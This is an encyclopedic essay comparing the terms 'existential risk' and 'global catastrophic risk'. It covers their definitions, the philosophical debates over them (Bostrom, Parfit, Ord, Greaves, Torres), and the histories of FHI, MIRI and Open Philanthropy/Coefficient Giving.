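# Existential risk and global catastrophic risk: two competing labels for work on the far future

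## Background: the far-future cause and its two names

The far-future cause is philanthropy and research meant to improve or protect humanity's prospects over centuries and beyond. Since the early 2000s, people working on it have used two names for the dangers. "Existential risk" refers to human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. "Global catastrophic risk" is broader and covers serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, though writers set different thresholds for it.

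The groups using the two names have always overlapped. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, coined "existential risk" and helped to spread "global catastrophic risk". In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he introduced an early draft of *Existential Risks* (2002) as a study of what "I call" existential risks, which is good evidence that the term was new. He and the astrophysicist Milan Cirkovic later edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection of essays by various experts. When the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, closed in 2024, its parting statement listed both terms among the ideas it had helped to start.

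People close to these events have not always distinguished between the two terms. Bostrom began another book in 2009, and one chapter of it grew into a bestseller on AI. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's first researchers, describes the original project as a book on existential risk. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, describes the same project as a book on catastrophic risks.

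### The ideas behind the cause

Worry about human extinction is much older than either name. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might wipe out humanity. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and colleagues argued that soot from the fires of a nuclear war could block out sunlight, ruin harvests and perhaps kill everyone. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, treat such people as forerunners because most of them studied one threat at a time. They date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which considered all the threats together and focused mainly on what humanity would lose if it never fulfilled its potential.

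Interest and support grew considerably after 2009 with the rise of effective altruism, a movement and field of research that tries to find the best ways of doing good and put them into practice. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, brought it together. Ord argued early on that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who doesn't compare them could easily forgo 99% of the good the money might have done. This argument isn't about the far future, and many effective altruists give money to fight malaria or improve the lives of farm animals.

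Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its adherents hold that the well-being of future people matters as much as that of people alive now, and that there may be very many future people. Sagan calculated that if humanity survives on Earth for another 10 million years, some 500 trillion people could still be born. Philosophers dispute the moral premise. Jan Narveson, whom Beard and Torres cite, thought that utilitarians should want to make existing people happy but be indifferent to whether extra happy people come into existence. People can also fear a pandemic or a nuclear war without being longtermists, because either could kill a great many people alive today.

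People in both movements compare projects by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Risk analysts use a similar method. Baum (2009), in a review of the 2008 volume, gives the usual definition of risk as probability times magnitude.

Suppose a funder can afford one of two programmes. The first would lower the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by one percentage point, which is worth 1 million lives in expectation (0.01 × 100 million). The second would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. If the funder counts only the 8 billion or so people now alive, the second programme is worth about 80,000 lives, far fewer than the first. If the funder also counts Sagan's 500 trillion future people, the second is worth about 5 billion lives, 5,000 times as many as the first.

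Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that, on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. But the example assumes that survivors of the smaller disaster recover completely, so that the 500 trillion arrive anyway. If they might not recover, the first programme also protects the distant future, and the ranking may reverse again.

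The probabilities in the example are also invented, and real ones are very hard to find. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, tries to estimate the expected effect of its grants. But for goals such as making a bioterrorist catastrophe less likely, it finds formal calculation for single grants less informative and relies more on qualitative comparison (Coefficient Giving, 2025). These funders more often use expected value to think about priorities than to calculate a number.

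### Hazards and outcomes

Both names for the cause refer to harmful outcomes, such as a billion deaths or extinction. Most people who work on the cause specialise in a hazard, a possible source of harm such as nuclear weapons, an engineered virus or AI.

The distinction matters because one hazard can lead to several outcomes with very different probabilities. A nuclear war might destroy a few cities, kill a billion people through famine, or conceivably kill everyone. In *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks* (2013), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, judged that new weapons or a natural pandemic were substantially less likely to kill all people than to kill many, because some people live in remote places and many governments probably maintain protected refuges. So "AI is an existential risk" is shorthand for the claim that AI has some worrying chance of leading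 to one particular kind of outcome. A person may reject that claim and still regard AI as a global catastrophic risk.

Researchers have classified these dangers both by outcome and by cause. Bostrom's 2002 classification uses outcomes, with separate headings for sudden extinction and for survival with permanently stunted prospects. The 2008 volume uses causes, with parts on risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. Beard and Torres see the practical appeal of classifying by cause, since a researcher can trace the path from a trigger to a disaster and look for a place to break it, but they doubt that this works well when many causes interact. Still, the classification by cause more closely resembles a funder's list of programmes, and a programme on pandemics can be labelled as work on existential risk or global catastrophic risk without any change in its daily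 work.

### The institutions

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years. The institute's early work was largely on the ethics of human enhancement, for which it had a European Union grant. Sandberg recalls that members sometimes had to research less relevant topics in those years to pay the bills. AI became a main subject from about 2011. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and funding rose substantially afterwards. Just before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff.

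In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Ough's account is less one-sided. A former member, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that the institute had constantly suffered serious harm from being uncooperative, and others told Ough that the philosophers, who prized articles in prestigious journals, had little regard for its work.

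The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By 2003, according to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and most of the institute's research moved to that problem. Today MIRI tries to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI, and it wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. Both "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" cover more than extinction.

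MIRI took its present name in January 2013. Singularity University had just acquired its annual conference, and the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion. In choosing the name, MIRI also drew on market research, in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan" (MIRI, 2013). This evidence is slight and comes from the organisation's own inquiries, but it suggests that a name can affect who is willing to join.

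The main funder in this history has changed its name several times. It began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a side project of GiveWell, which until then had looked mainly for outstanding charities in fields it had chosen in advance. GiveWell opened the project to any form of giving in any sector, planned to spend a quarter of its research time on it, and started with at least $1 million from donors. Its partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the project began to explore global catastrophic risks in 2013.

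In August 2014 GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, explained that "open" meant both open to many possible causes and open about the work. Karnofsky also wanted to separate the brand from GiveWell's, because the project was becoming very different from the search for evidence-backed charities serving the global poor. The project became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 and dropped the word "Project" from its name in late 2019.

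The latest change came on 18 November 2025, when Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the main reason was that the organisation had long operated as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, and many outsiders still thought the two were the same. By then it was also working with other donors, who gave over $100 million through it in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. Two lesser reasons were that people confused it with better-known organisations and that "open" no longer fit. In its early years it had published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but it could not keep this up as it grew. In the new name, "co" stands for collaboration and "efficient" for cost-effectiveness, and a coefficient multiplies what is next to it.

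None of these reasons concerns the choice between existential and global catastrophic risk, and the organisation kept the label "global catastrophic risk" after the change. It turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can join. According to *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, one of them is the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. AI has a separate fund, Navigating Transformative AI.

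### A dated outline

- 2002: Bostrom's paper on existential risks appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a year after its first version.
- 2008: Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks* in July, and the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on the same subject. Sandberg credits the book and the conference with bringing together a field that covered both kinds of risk. Yudkowsky was one of the speakers.
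- 2013: In May Karnofsky published GiveWell's list of possible global catastrophic risks. It had seven entries, which ranged from more powerful weapons to an oppressive government with power over much of the world. Bostrom's paper on existential risk as a global priority came out in the journal *Global Policy* in the same year.
- 2015: The philosopher Nick Beckstead and others disputed whether people who care about the far future should concentrate on extinction. Open Philanthropy began its work on AI safety.
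- The present: The Future of Humanity Institute has gone, though former members continue its research elsewhere. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $4 billion to all its causes together. The vocabulary of catastrophe has spread to legislation and to AI companies' documents.

The two labels raise three questions: which disasters each one covers, what a funder who adopts one should do differently from a funder who adopts the other, and which donors, researchers and officials each name attracts or puts off. Answering one question does not answer the others. For example, two donors may agree about how likely civilisation is to recover from a disaster, and support the same projects for the same reasons, while only one is comfortable with the word "existential".

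## What existential risk means

Existential risk began as one cell in a grid that Bostrom used in 2002 to sort risks by scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly each of them would suffer). The grid leaves out a third dimension, probability.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
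| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom counts an outcome as terminal if it irreversibly cripples people's chances of living the sort of life they want, even if it kills no one. Examples are a life sentence in prison for one person and permanent enslavement for a people. The short definition of existential risk applies the same idea to everyone. An existential risk is one that, if it came to pass, "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

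Disasters that are not existential risks can still be dreadful. Bostrom counts a world war with conventional weapons as global but endurable. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, though it might be terminal for the cities under attack. All-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union was an existential risk because it might have killed everyone or permanently destroyed civilisation.

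### The revision of 2013

Ageing was hard to classify on Bostrom's first grid. It kills everybody, so it looks both global and terminal, but humanity survives because each generation has children. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, suspects that this is why Bostrom later added future generations to the scale.

By 2013 Bostrom divided scope into five steps: personal, local, global, trans-generational (harm to numerous generations) and pan-generational (harm to all or almost all future generations). He replaced intensity with severity, which had three steps: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. A crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. Existential risks are at least pan-generational and at least crushing. Bostrom writes "at least" because worse things are conceivable, such as lives much worse than death, or a disaster that stops intelligent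 life from arising anywhere within reach.

Bostrom also reworded the definition. An existential risk now threatens either the "premature" extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction ...". The word "premature" matters because humanity will die out eventually, at the latest when the universe runs out of usable energy. If people had achieved a good part of what they could by then, Bostrom would call that an existential success.

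Bostrom also divided existential risks into four classes. They depend on the idea of technological maturity, a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there. Civilisation might collapse for good, level off, or go through one collapse and recovery after another.
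- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that nobody can put right and that yields only a small part of the possible value. Things may go badly from the start, or begin well and be bound to decay.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and loses them later, perhaps to hostile aliens. Bostrom thinks people today can do nothing about this except get the earlier stages right.

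Toby Ord gives a shorter definition: an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk is a risk that threatens such destruction. This covers extinction without naming it, since extinction would destroy that potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three ways of getting locked into a bad future: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form.

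Ord's wording also separates the event from the chance that it will happen, which many writers fail to do. The research group Convergence Analysis cites a biosecurity paper that gave certain pandemics a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, this makes no sense, because any global pandemic carries at least a tiny risk of extinction. The intended meaning was presumably a one in ten thousand chance of extinction.

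### Parfit's comparison

Bostrom's argument for giving this category its own name relies on a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit later supervised Ord's doctorate, and Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* traces the origins of Ord's book to that doctorate.

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people believe the opposite.

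If only deaths count, most people are right that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill 80 million more. Parfit also counted the future that extinction would prevent. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years. Bostrom roughly calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth sustainably for that long, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length, over a million times the number killed in the first war.

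Parfit's conclusion assumes that a future full of people would be a great good and its absence a great loss. Bostrom's version assumes that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up across people, and that it doesn't depend on when a life takes place or whether it has already begun. Many philosophers disagree, and Hilary Greaves (2023) lists some of the reasons in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. On a "person-affecting" view, which judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, it is unclear how bad extinction is. People who give far more weight to suffering than to happiness may not think extinction is bad at all. Others believe the world would be better off without humans because they do so much harm to animals.

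The argument also has factual premises. The future must be long and mostly worth living, no other intelligent species can be likely to take humanity's place, and the survivors of the 99% war must have a good chance of rebuilding. If that chance is *r*, going from peace to the 99% war loses a share 1 − *r* of the future, and going on to extinction loses the remaining share *r*. With a future as large as Bostrom's, the present deaths hardly affect the comparison, so the second gap is larger only if *r* is more than about a half. Torres similarly argues that a permanent, worldwide tyranny could rule out worthwhile lives as effectively as annihilation, so the gap between peace and the worst survivable disasters may be as great as Parfit's second gap.

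A person can reach a similar conclusion without adding up lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast project, or network of projects, to which people owe some loyalty. This project includes the search for knowledge, the hope of a more just society, and the lives of one's grandchildren. Extinction would end it, and a permanent collapse would ruin most of it.

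Bostrom derived a rule of thumb called maxipok from the size of the loss. It says to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation, more than almost any ordinary project could. Bostrom meant the rule for people acting from an impersonal concern for humankind, and he accepts that there are other moral ends.

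### Three hard cases

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that a worldwide "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" would be extremely horrible, and terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups. But humanity could eventually recover, so it would be an endurable disaster. A world government that used advanced surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt forever would be an existential catastrophe, even if the two regimes had the same ideology, police and number of victims for their first ten years.

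A regime's takeover can be an existential catastrophe even if the regime eventually falls. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a regime that rules for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano ruins the harvests and everyone dies. They count the takeover as the existential catastrophe because, by the time of the eruption, humanity had already lost nearly everything it could have hoped for, and some disaster was bound to wipe it out eventually.

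Suppose that civilisation collapses and takes 5,000 years to recover. That is roughly as long as people have had writing, and about 200 generations would live and die in that time. But it is only one part in 200,000 of the billion years that Parfit had in mind. Bostrom, discussing how soon an advanced civilisation must put its resources to good use, calls a delay of even several million years "brief". On this view, the collapse is not an existential catastrophe. *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on the effective altruists' discussion site, the EA Forum, counts a collapse as existential only if it is both global and irreversible, and classes a global but reversible one as a global catastrophe.

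This answer follows from the definition, though many people will find it cold. It would change if something prevented recovery. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that survivors might find the most accessible coal, oil and minerals already used up. But they might also have plenty of records of today's technology to work from.

The last case is a flourishing civilisation of AI systems with no humans left. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its species, because he sees no reason to think that what matters about people depends on their biology. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a similar view from Ord, who writes that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. So the end of the human species need not be an existential catastrophe if its AI successors really do flourish.

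Much then depends on whether the machines are conscious. Bostrom describes a future in which machines without consciousness have replaced biological minds. He classes it as a flawed realisation because, although it might be very wealthy and capable, arguably nobody would be there to enjoy it. Greaves accordingly includes the word "sentient" in her definition of extinction. She adds in a note that even unfeeling machines might not be a catastrophe if they went on to create many other beings with good lives.

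Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, offers a counterexample to Bostrom's definition. In it, the first human mind copied into a computer belongs to a religious extremist. The copy multiplies, and its descendants make themselves superintelligent, kill every human being, and then colonise space and flourish. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and kept its potential, so by Bostrom's definition this is not an existential catastrophe. Yet Bostrom clearly regards a superintelligence killing humanity as an existential risk.

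Torres calls this the problem of bad extinction and pairs it with a problem of good extinction. Over millions of years, *Homo sapiens* might evolve into a wiser and kinder species, and anyone who equates existential risk with the end of *Homo sapiens* would have to call that a disaster. Torres tentatively defines the victims as the current population or any future population "that we care about". This deals with both examples, but people who disagree about AI successors would then disagree about the definition too. A defender of Bostrom could keep the original wording and answer that killing 8 billion people is a monstrous crime however it is classified.

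### Disputes over the words

Torres's more basic complaint is that the field switches between two definitions. One is Bostrom's, and the other, which Torres found more often in practice, covers only human extinction. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge described an existential risk on its website as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species". Bostrom himself, in his 2002 paper, described it more loosely as one where "humankind as a whole is imperiled".

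The confusion persists even among people who know the field well. In an online discussion, MacAskill pointed to a writer who had equated a 20% existential risk with an 80% chance of survival. This is wrong under Bostrom's definition, because some existential catastrophes leave many survivors. A reader who takes the 20% for a chance of death will think the danger to their own life is greater than the writer's estimate implies.

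Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" when that is what is meant, because most people understand it at once, whereas "existential risk" is jargon. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that many existential catastrophes do not obviously concern anyone's existence. But a different name for the broad concept would still need a definition. She suggests one could also reply that the existence of a flourishing future is at stake.

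Torres also criticised the grid, mainly in the form it had taken by 2008. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how far a harm spreads in space, but "transgenerational" also describes how long it lasts. A harmful mutation that begins in one person and passes to all their descendants has no proper place on such a scale. The grid also oddly labels some survivable events "terminal". Bostrom's later term "crushing" avoids this problem, but the 2013 scale still mixes space and time.

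These faults are in a diagram, and Torres did not think they invalidated the concept. Torres first suggested reserving the term for extinction, but two weeks later found reasons to include the worst survivable disasters. Humanity could not recover from either, or learn from the mistake to avoid the next one.

A more serious problem is that people disagree about what would fulfil humanity's "potential". A transhumanist, who wants people to use technology to overcome their biological limits, may think that humanity fulfils its potential by becoming something more than human. Torres points out that an anarcho-primitivist might say the same about a return to hunting and gathering, and no fact settles their disagreement. On Bostrom's scheme, a peaceful farming society that lasted until the Earth became uninhabitable would count as permanent stagnation, however contented its members were. Beard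 and Torres trace the definition to transhumanism and to a form of utilitarianism that seeks to maximise total well-being. They warn that most people share neither view and may therefore find the whole field absurd.

Bostrom concedes that the concept is partly a matter of values. He replies that the concept of democracy is too, yet people can still see that a black hole is not a democracy. Almost everyone would agree that a small population living miserably in a ruined environment, with great technology unused, had fallen far short of its potential. He also argues that people who are unsure what the best future is have a reason to keep their options open, which an existential catastrophe would prevent. This reply is good for extinction and permanent tyranny but weaker for the contented farmers, who may have considered the alternatives and rejected them.

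### How much must be lost, and by what measure

Ord deliberately leaves the threshold for an existential catastrophe vague. On his account, most of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains, but there may still be a remote chance of recovery. Bostrom's definition requires the loss to be permanent, which is harder to reconcile with such a chance. Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a world dictatorship from which humanity has a slight chance of escaping. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, since the reasons to avoid it are the same as for any other. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, so the dictatorship would not meet Bostrom's definition. Torres raises a similar objection, that a civilisation crippled for a billion years would not qualify if it then recovered.

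Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves turns this idea into a more exact test. Let V be the expected value of the future as things stand, V_C its expected value if some event C happens, and V_X its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. C is an existential catastrophe if

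V − V_C > α(V − V_X),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves says that one might set α at 90% but that 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks some vagueness is desirable here, because the concept is vague too.

The choice of threshold can determine whether a world dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose V is 100, V_X is 0, and life under the dictatorship has no net value. If people have a 1% chance of overthrowing the regime and regaining everything, the takeover reduces the expected value of the future from 100 to 1, which is an existential catastrophe whether the threshold is 50% or 90%. If they have a 30% chance, the expected value falls by 70%, which is enough at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold.

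The threshold also affects what maxipok recommends. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that focusing exclusively on existential risk would be justified if the likely futures were all either close to the best possible or nearly worthless. They reject that view of the future. They think that values, institutions and the distribution of power may become fixed in the coming century, and that people could greatly improve the long-term future by influencing which ones do. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a short version of the argument, replied that most such lock-ins would leave a world less than 10% as good as it might have been, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. If so, maxipok still holds, but following it would require work on a much wider range of problems than extinction.

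Greaves's test can give a different result if it uses actual value instead of expected value. Suppose the dictatorship was very likely to last, but people overthrow it after 50 years. The takeover was an existential catastrophe by expected value, but not by actual value, because most of the future's value was never lost. The revolution was an "existential eucatastrophe", Cotton-Barratt and Ord's term for an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future.

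Defining existential catastrophe by actual value leads to some peculiar results. Helping a stranger across the road slightly alters who meets whom, and so which children are born. If a chain of such accidents ended a century later in a permanent tyranny, helping the stranger would, by that definition, have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not obviously a problem, since nobody could have foreseen the outcome or would have had a reason to act differently.

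Greaves still prefers to define an existential catastrophe by expected value, as one that permanently destroys most of humanity's expected value. She requires permanence because of an admittedly unrealistic example in which a sadist creates and tortures so many people this century that their suffering outweighs everything expected after 2200, and then life returns to normal. The loss would qualify on size alone, but it doesn't depress the whole of the future, as the disasters that worry people in this field do. She does not regard her arguments for this definition as conclusive.

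### Forecasts that nobody can check

If a world dictatorship took power, or a war killed 99% of humanity, the people still alive could begin counting the dead the next day, but it might take thousands of years to learn whether the event was an existential catastrophe. That depends on whether the regime lasts, whether the survivors rebuild, and whether what they build is any good.

Using expected value only partly solves this problem. People can apply the label on the first day, but they must estimate the chance of recovery and cannot check the estimate. They may also have different evidence. Greaves describes a dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent. Only its inner circle knows it is permanent, so everyone else still has reason to hope for a successful revolt. She accepts that, on her definition, whether the label applies depends on who is judging and when.

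An existential catastrophe also doesn't have to look like a disaster when it happens. Ord dates an existential catastrophe from climate change to the point of no return, which may come long before the worst damage. He also imagines people deliberately replacing themselves with machines, without realising that the machines can't feel anything. He compares such cases to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the decision may do lasting harm.

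People trying to prevent a catastrophe need only a reasonable estimate of the risk, which puts them in a better position than people trying to classify one. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific head, ordered a study beforehand. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk because, given what was known at the time, there was some chance that it would end the world. Risk in this sense depends on what people know, so a calculation can reduce or remove it without any change to the bomb.

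## What global catastrophic risk means

The best-known early definition of global catastrophic risk, from Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, is based on deaths and economic damage, which people can count soon after a disaster. Later writers have defined the term in other ways, and some of their definitions are very close to Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

### The 2008 volume

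Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledge that the term global catastrophic risk "lacks a sharp definition", and they use it loosely for any risk that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". Volcanic eruptions, pandemics, nuclear accidents, worldwide tyranny, scientific experiments that get out of control and economic collapse could all qualify.

The editors then say that a disaster that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, is too small to count as a global catastrophe. One that kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, counts even if part of the world escapes it. The editors see no need yet for an exact cut-off between these two levels, which are a factor of a thousand apart. Both levels implicitly equate one death with $1 million of damage, a rate they don't defend.

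By this standard, global catastrophes have happened many times, though as far as anyone knows, no existential catastrophe ever has. The editors' list, which they call very partial, includes the Black Death, the influenza pandemic of 1918, both world wars, the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, and the smallpox and other diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas. Some of these disasters happened almost entirely within one country, so the death toll evidently mattered more to the editors than geographic spread.

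The book also expands Bostrom's 2002 grid, adding "trans-generational" to the scale of scope and "imperceptible" to the scale of intensity. Global catastrophic risks fill the four cells where the scope is global or trans-generational and the harm is endurable or terminal. The 1918 influenza is included as a global but endurable harm, while global warming of a thousandth of a degree is excluded because nobody would notice it. Existential risks occupy only the most extreme of these cells, so the editors call them a subset of global catastrophic risks.

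The editors group these risks together because they have causes and effects in common, though they acknowledge that readers may find the subject unfocused. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nuclear war would all change the climate by filling the atmosphere with soot and other particles. Many disasters would also do much of their harm by disrupting society. Some problems of method are common to all of them too. Yudkowsky's chapter on the psychological biases that distort people's judgement of risk, for example, applies to asteroids as much as to pandemics.

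The editors argue that somebody has to compare the dangers because attention is scarce and protection is expensive. People who study one risk at a time may focus on whichever one has caught the public's imagination. They may also adopt a precaution that reduces one danger but makes another worse.

Bostrom and Cirkovic hoped to reach academics who specialised in one of the risks, professionals in insurance, finance and business, policy analysts, activists, and anyone curious about what might go wrong. Peter Taylor, a contributor who worked at the insurance market Lloyd's, argued that insurers can't cover such disasters, since there might be nobody left to collect, but that their methods of assessing risk are still useful. An insurer can work with a threshold in deaths or dollars, but would have little professional use for a definition that depends on how civilisation is doing in a million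 years.

The editors produced the book partly to encourage more research on existential risk, but they aimed for "a broader foundation of systematic thinking" about large dangers of every kind. They don't say exactly why, though just before this they say that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than a lesser one depends heavily on disputed questions of value, above all how much weight to give to people who may never exist. A reader can leave those questions open and still want to prevent a pandemic that kills 10 million. Bostrom, one of the editors, had already argued that for many theories that add up well-being, maximising expected value amounts in practice to minimising existential risk. The editors cite this argument in a footnote, but the book doesn't depend on it.

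This breadth affected which risks the book covers. The editors acknowledge that their topics lean somewhat towards smaller risks that scientists had studied more, and warn readers not to judge a risk's importance by the number of pages it gets. They also include dangers that are probably not real, such as a particle collider destroying the world. They count these as risks as long as people are unsure about them, as Bostrom does with the first atomic bomb test.

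Baum, then a geographer at Pennsylvania State University, reviewed the book warmly. Its 22 chapters, by 25 authors, covered dangers that separate groups of researchers had usually studied alone, and Baum thought that global catastrophic risk was becoming a field in its own right. Comparing the risks also revealed disagreements, for instance over whether certain physics experiments should go ahead. Baum's main complaints were that the book had no chapter on biodiversity loss and nothing on formal methods of gathering expert opinion. The review also hoped for a sequel about how to respond to the risks.

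Baum writes in the review that the editors define global catastrophes as events that cause roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, or more. This slightly changes their definition, because they offered those figures as an example of something clearly large enough, not as a minimum.

The volume seems to have been the first edited collection on the subject. Baum mentions no other from 2008 or before. He lists five earlier works, by John Leslie, Martin Rees, Richard Posner, Jason Matheny and Cass Sunstein, and notes that each had a single author. They have titles such as *The End of the World*, *Our Final Century* and *Worst-Case Scenarios*, and none of the titles includes "global catastrophic risk".

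### Damage, deaths and trajectories

Definitions of global catastrophic risk fall roughly into three groups. Some are based on a fixed amount of damage, some on a fixed share of the world's population, and others on a change in the long-run course of civilisation.

A threshold based on a fixed amount of damage is easy to check but goes out of date. Arepo (2022) makes this point about the 2008 markers in the EA Forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, noting that the world economy had grown to about two and a half times its size of 20 years earlier. A $10 trillion loss around 2000 was therefore about two and a half times as large, relative to the economy, as the same loss in 2022. If growth continues at that rate, such a loss will hardly be noticeable in a century. The markers also don't specify a period, although ten million deaths in a month are a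 different sort of event from ten million over several decades.

Covid-19 passes both markers, which shows how low they are. *For the Good of the Globe*, a paper on states' moral duties to prevent biological disasters, puts excess deaths at around 15 million in 2020 and 2021, and Arepo puts the economic loss at more than $10 trillion. Yet Arepo is unsure whether longtermists in practice treat the pandemic as a global catastrophe. Specialists in biological risk often reserve the term for something much worse.

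The best-known definition by share of population comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation. As quoted by ScienceAlert, it defines a global catastrophe as something that would kill "approximately a tenth of the world's population, or have a comparable impact". With 8 billion people alive, a tenth is 800 million, 80 times the larger of the 2008 markers. This threshold rises with the population, so it doesn't go out of date as a fixed number of deaths does.

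Very few events in history reach this threshold. In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Beckstead (2015) gives estimates of 1–4% of the world's population killed in the First World War, 2–4% in the Second and 3–5% in the 1918 influenza pandemic. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%. Sebastian Farquhar gave similar figures in HuffPost, with the influenza killing as many as one person in twenty, and the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian each killing nearer one in six.

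Farquhar's article begins with the 1918 influenza as an example of a global catastrophe, though by the article's own figure the pandemic killed only half as many people as the definition requires. It also mentions the Cuban Missile Crisis, which did not lead to nuclear war. The second example is easier to defend, because a risk concerns what might happen. President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even, and a nuclear war might well have killed a tenth of humanity.

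The third family of definitions does not depend on the number of deaths. In February 2014, a few months before it took that name, Open Philanthropy published an overview that used "global catastrophic risk" for risks that could change humanity's "very long-term trajectory" for the worse. Its examples ranged from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards, through the end of industrial civilisation, to human extinction.

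Jaime Yassif, who worked on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, gave a stricter working definition in 2017. Under it, a global catastrophic risk could "permanently alter" the course of civilisation and so undermine its long-term potential or, at worst, threaten its survival. Permanence and potential are also central to Bostrom's definition of existential risk. The main difference is that Bostrom requires the loss to be drastic.

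Yassif later adopted a somewhat looser definition for biological risks. In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) include events "of tremendous scale" that could severely damage civilisation and might endanger its long-term survival. Civilisation can recover from severe damage, so this definition no longer clearly requires a permanent change. They still call Covid-19 only "a warning shot".

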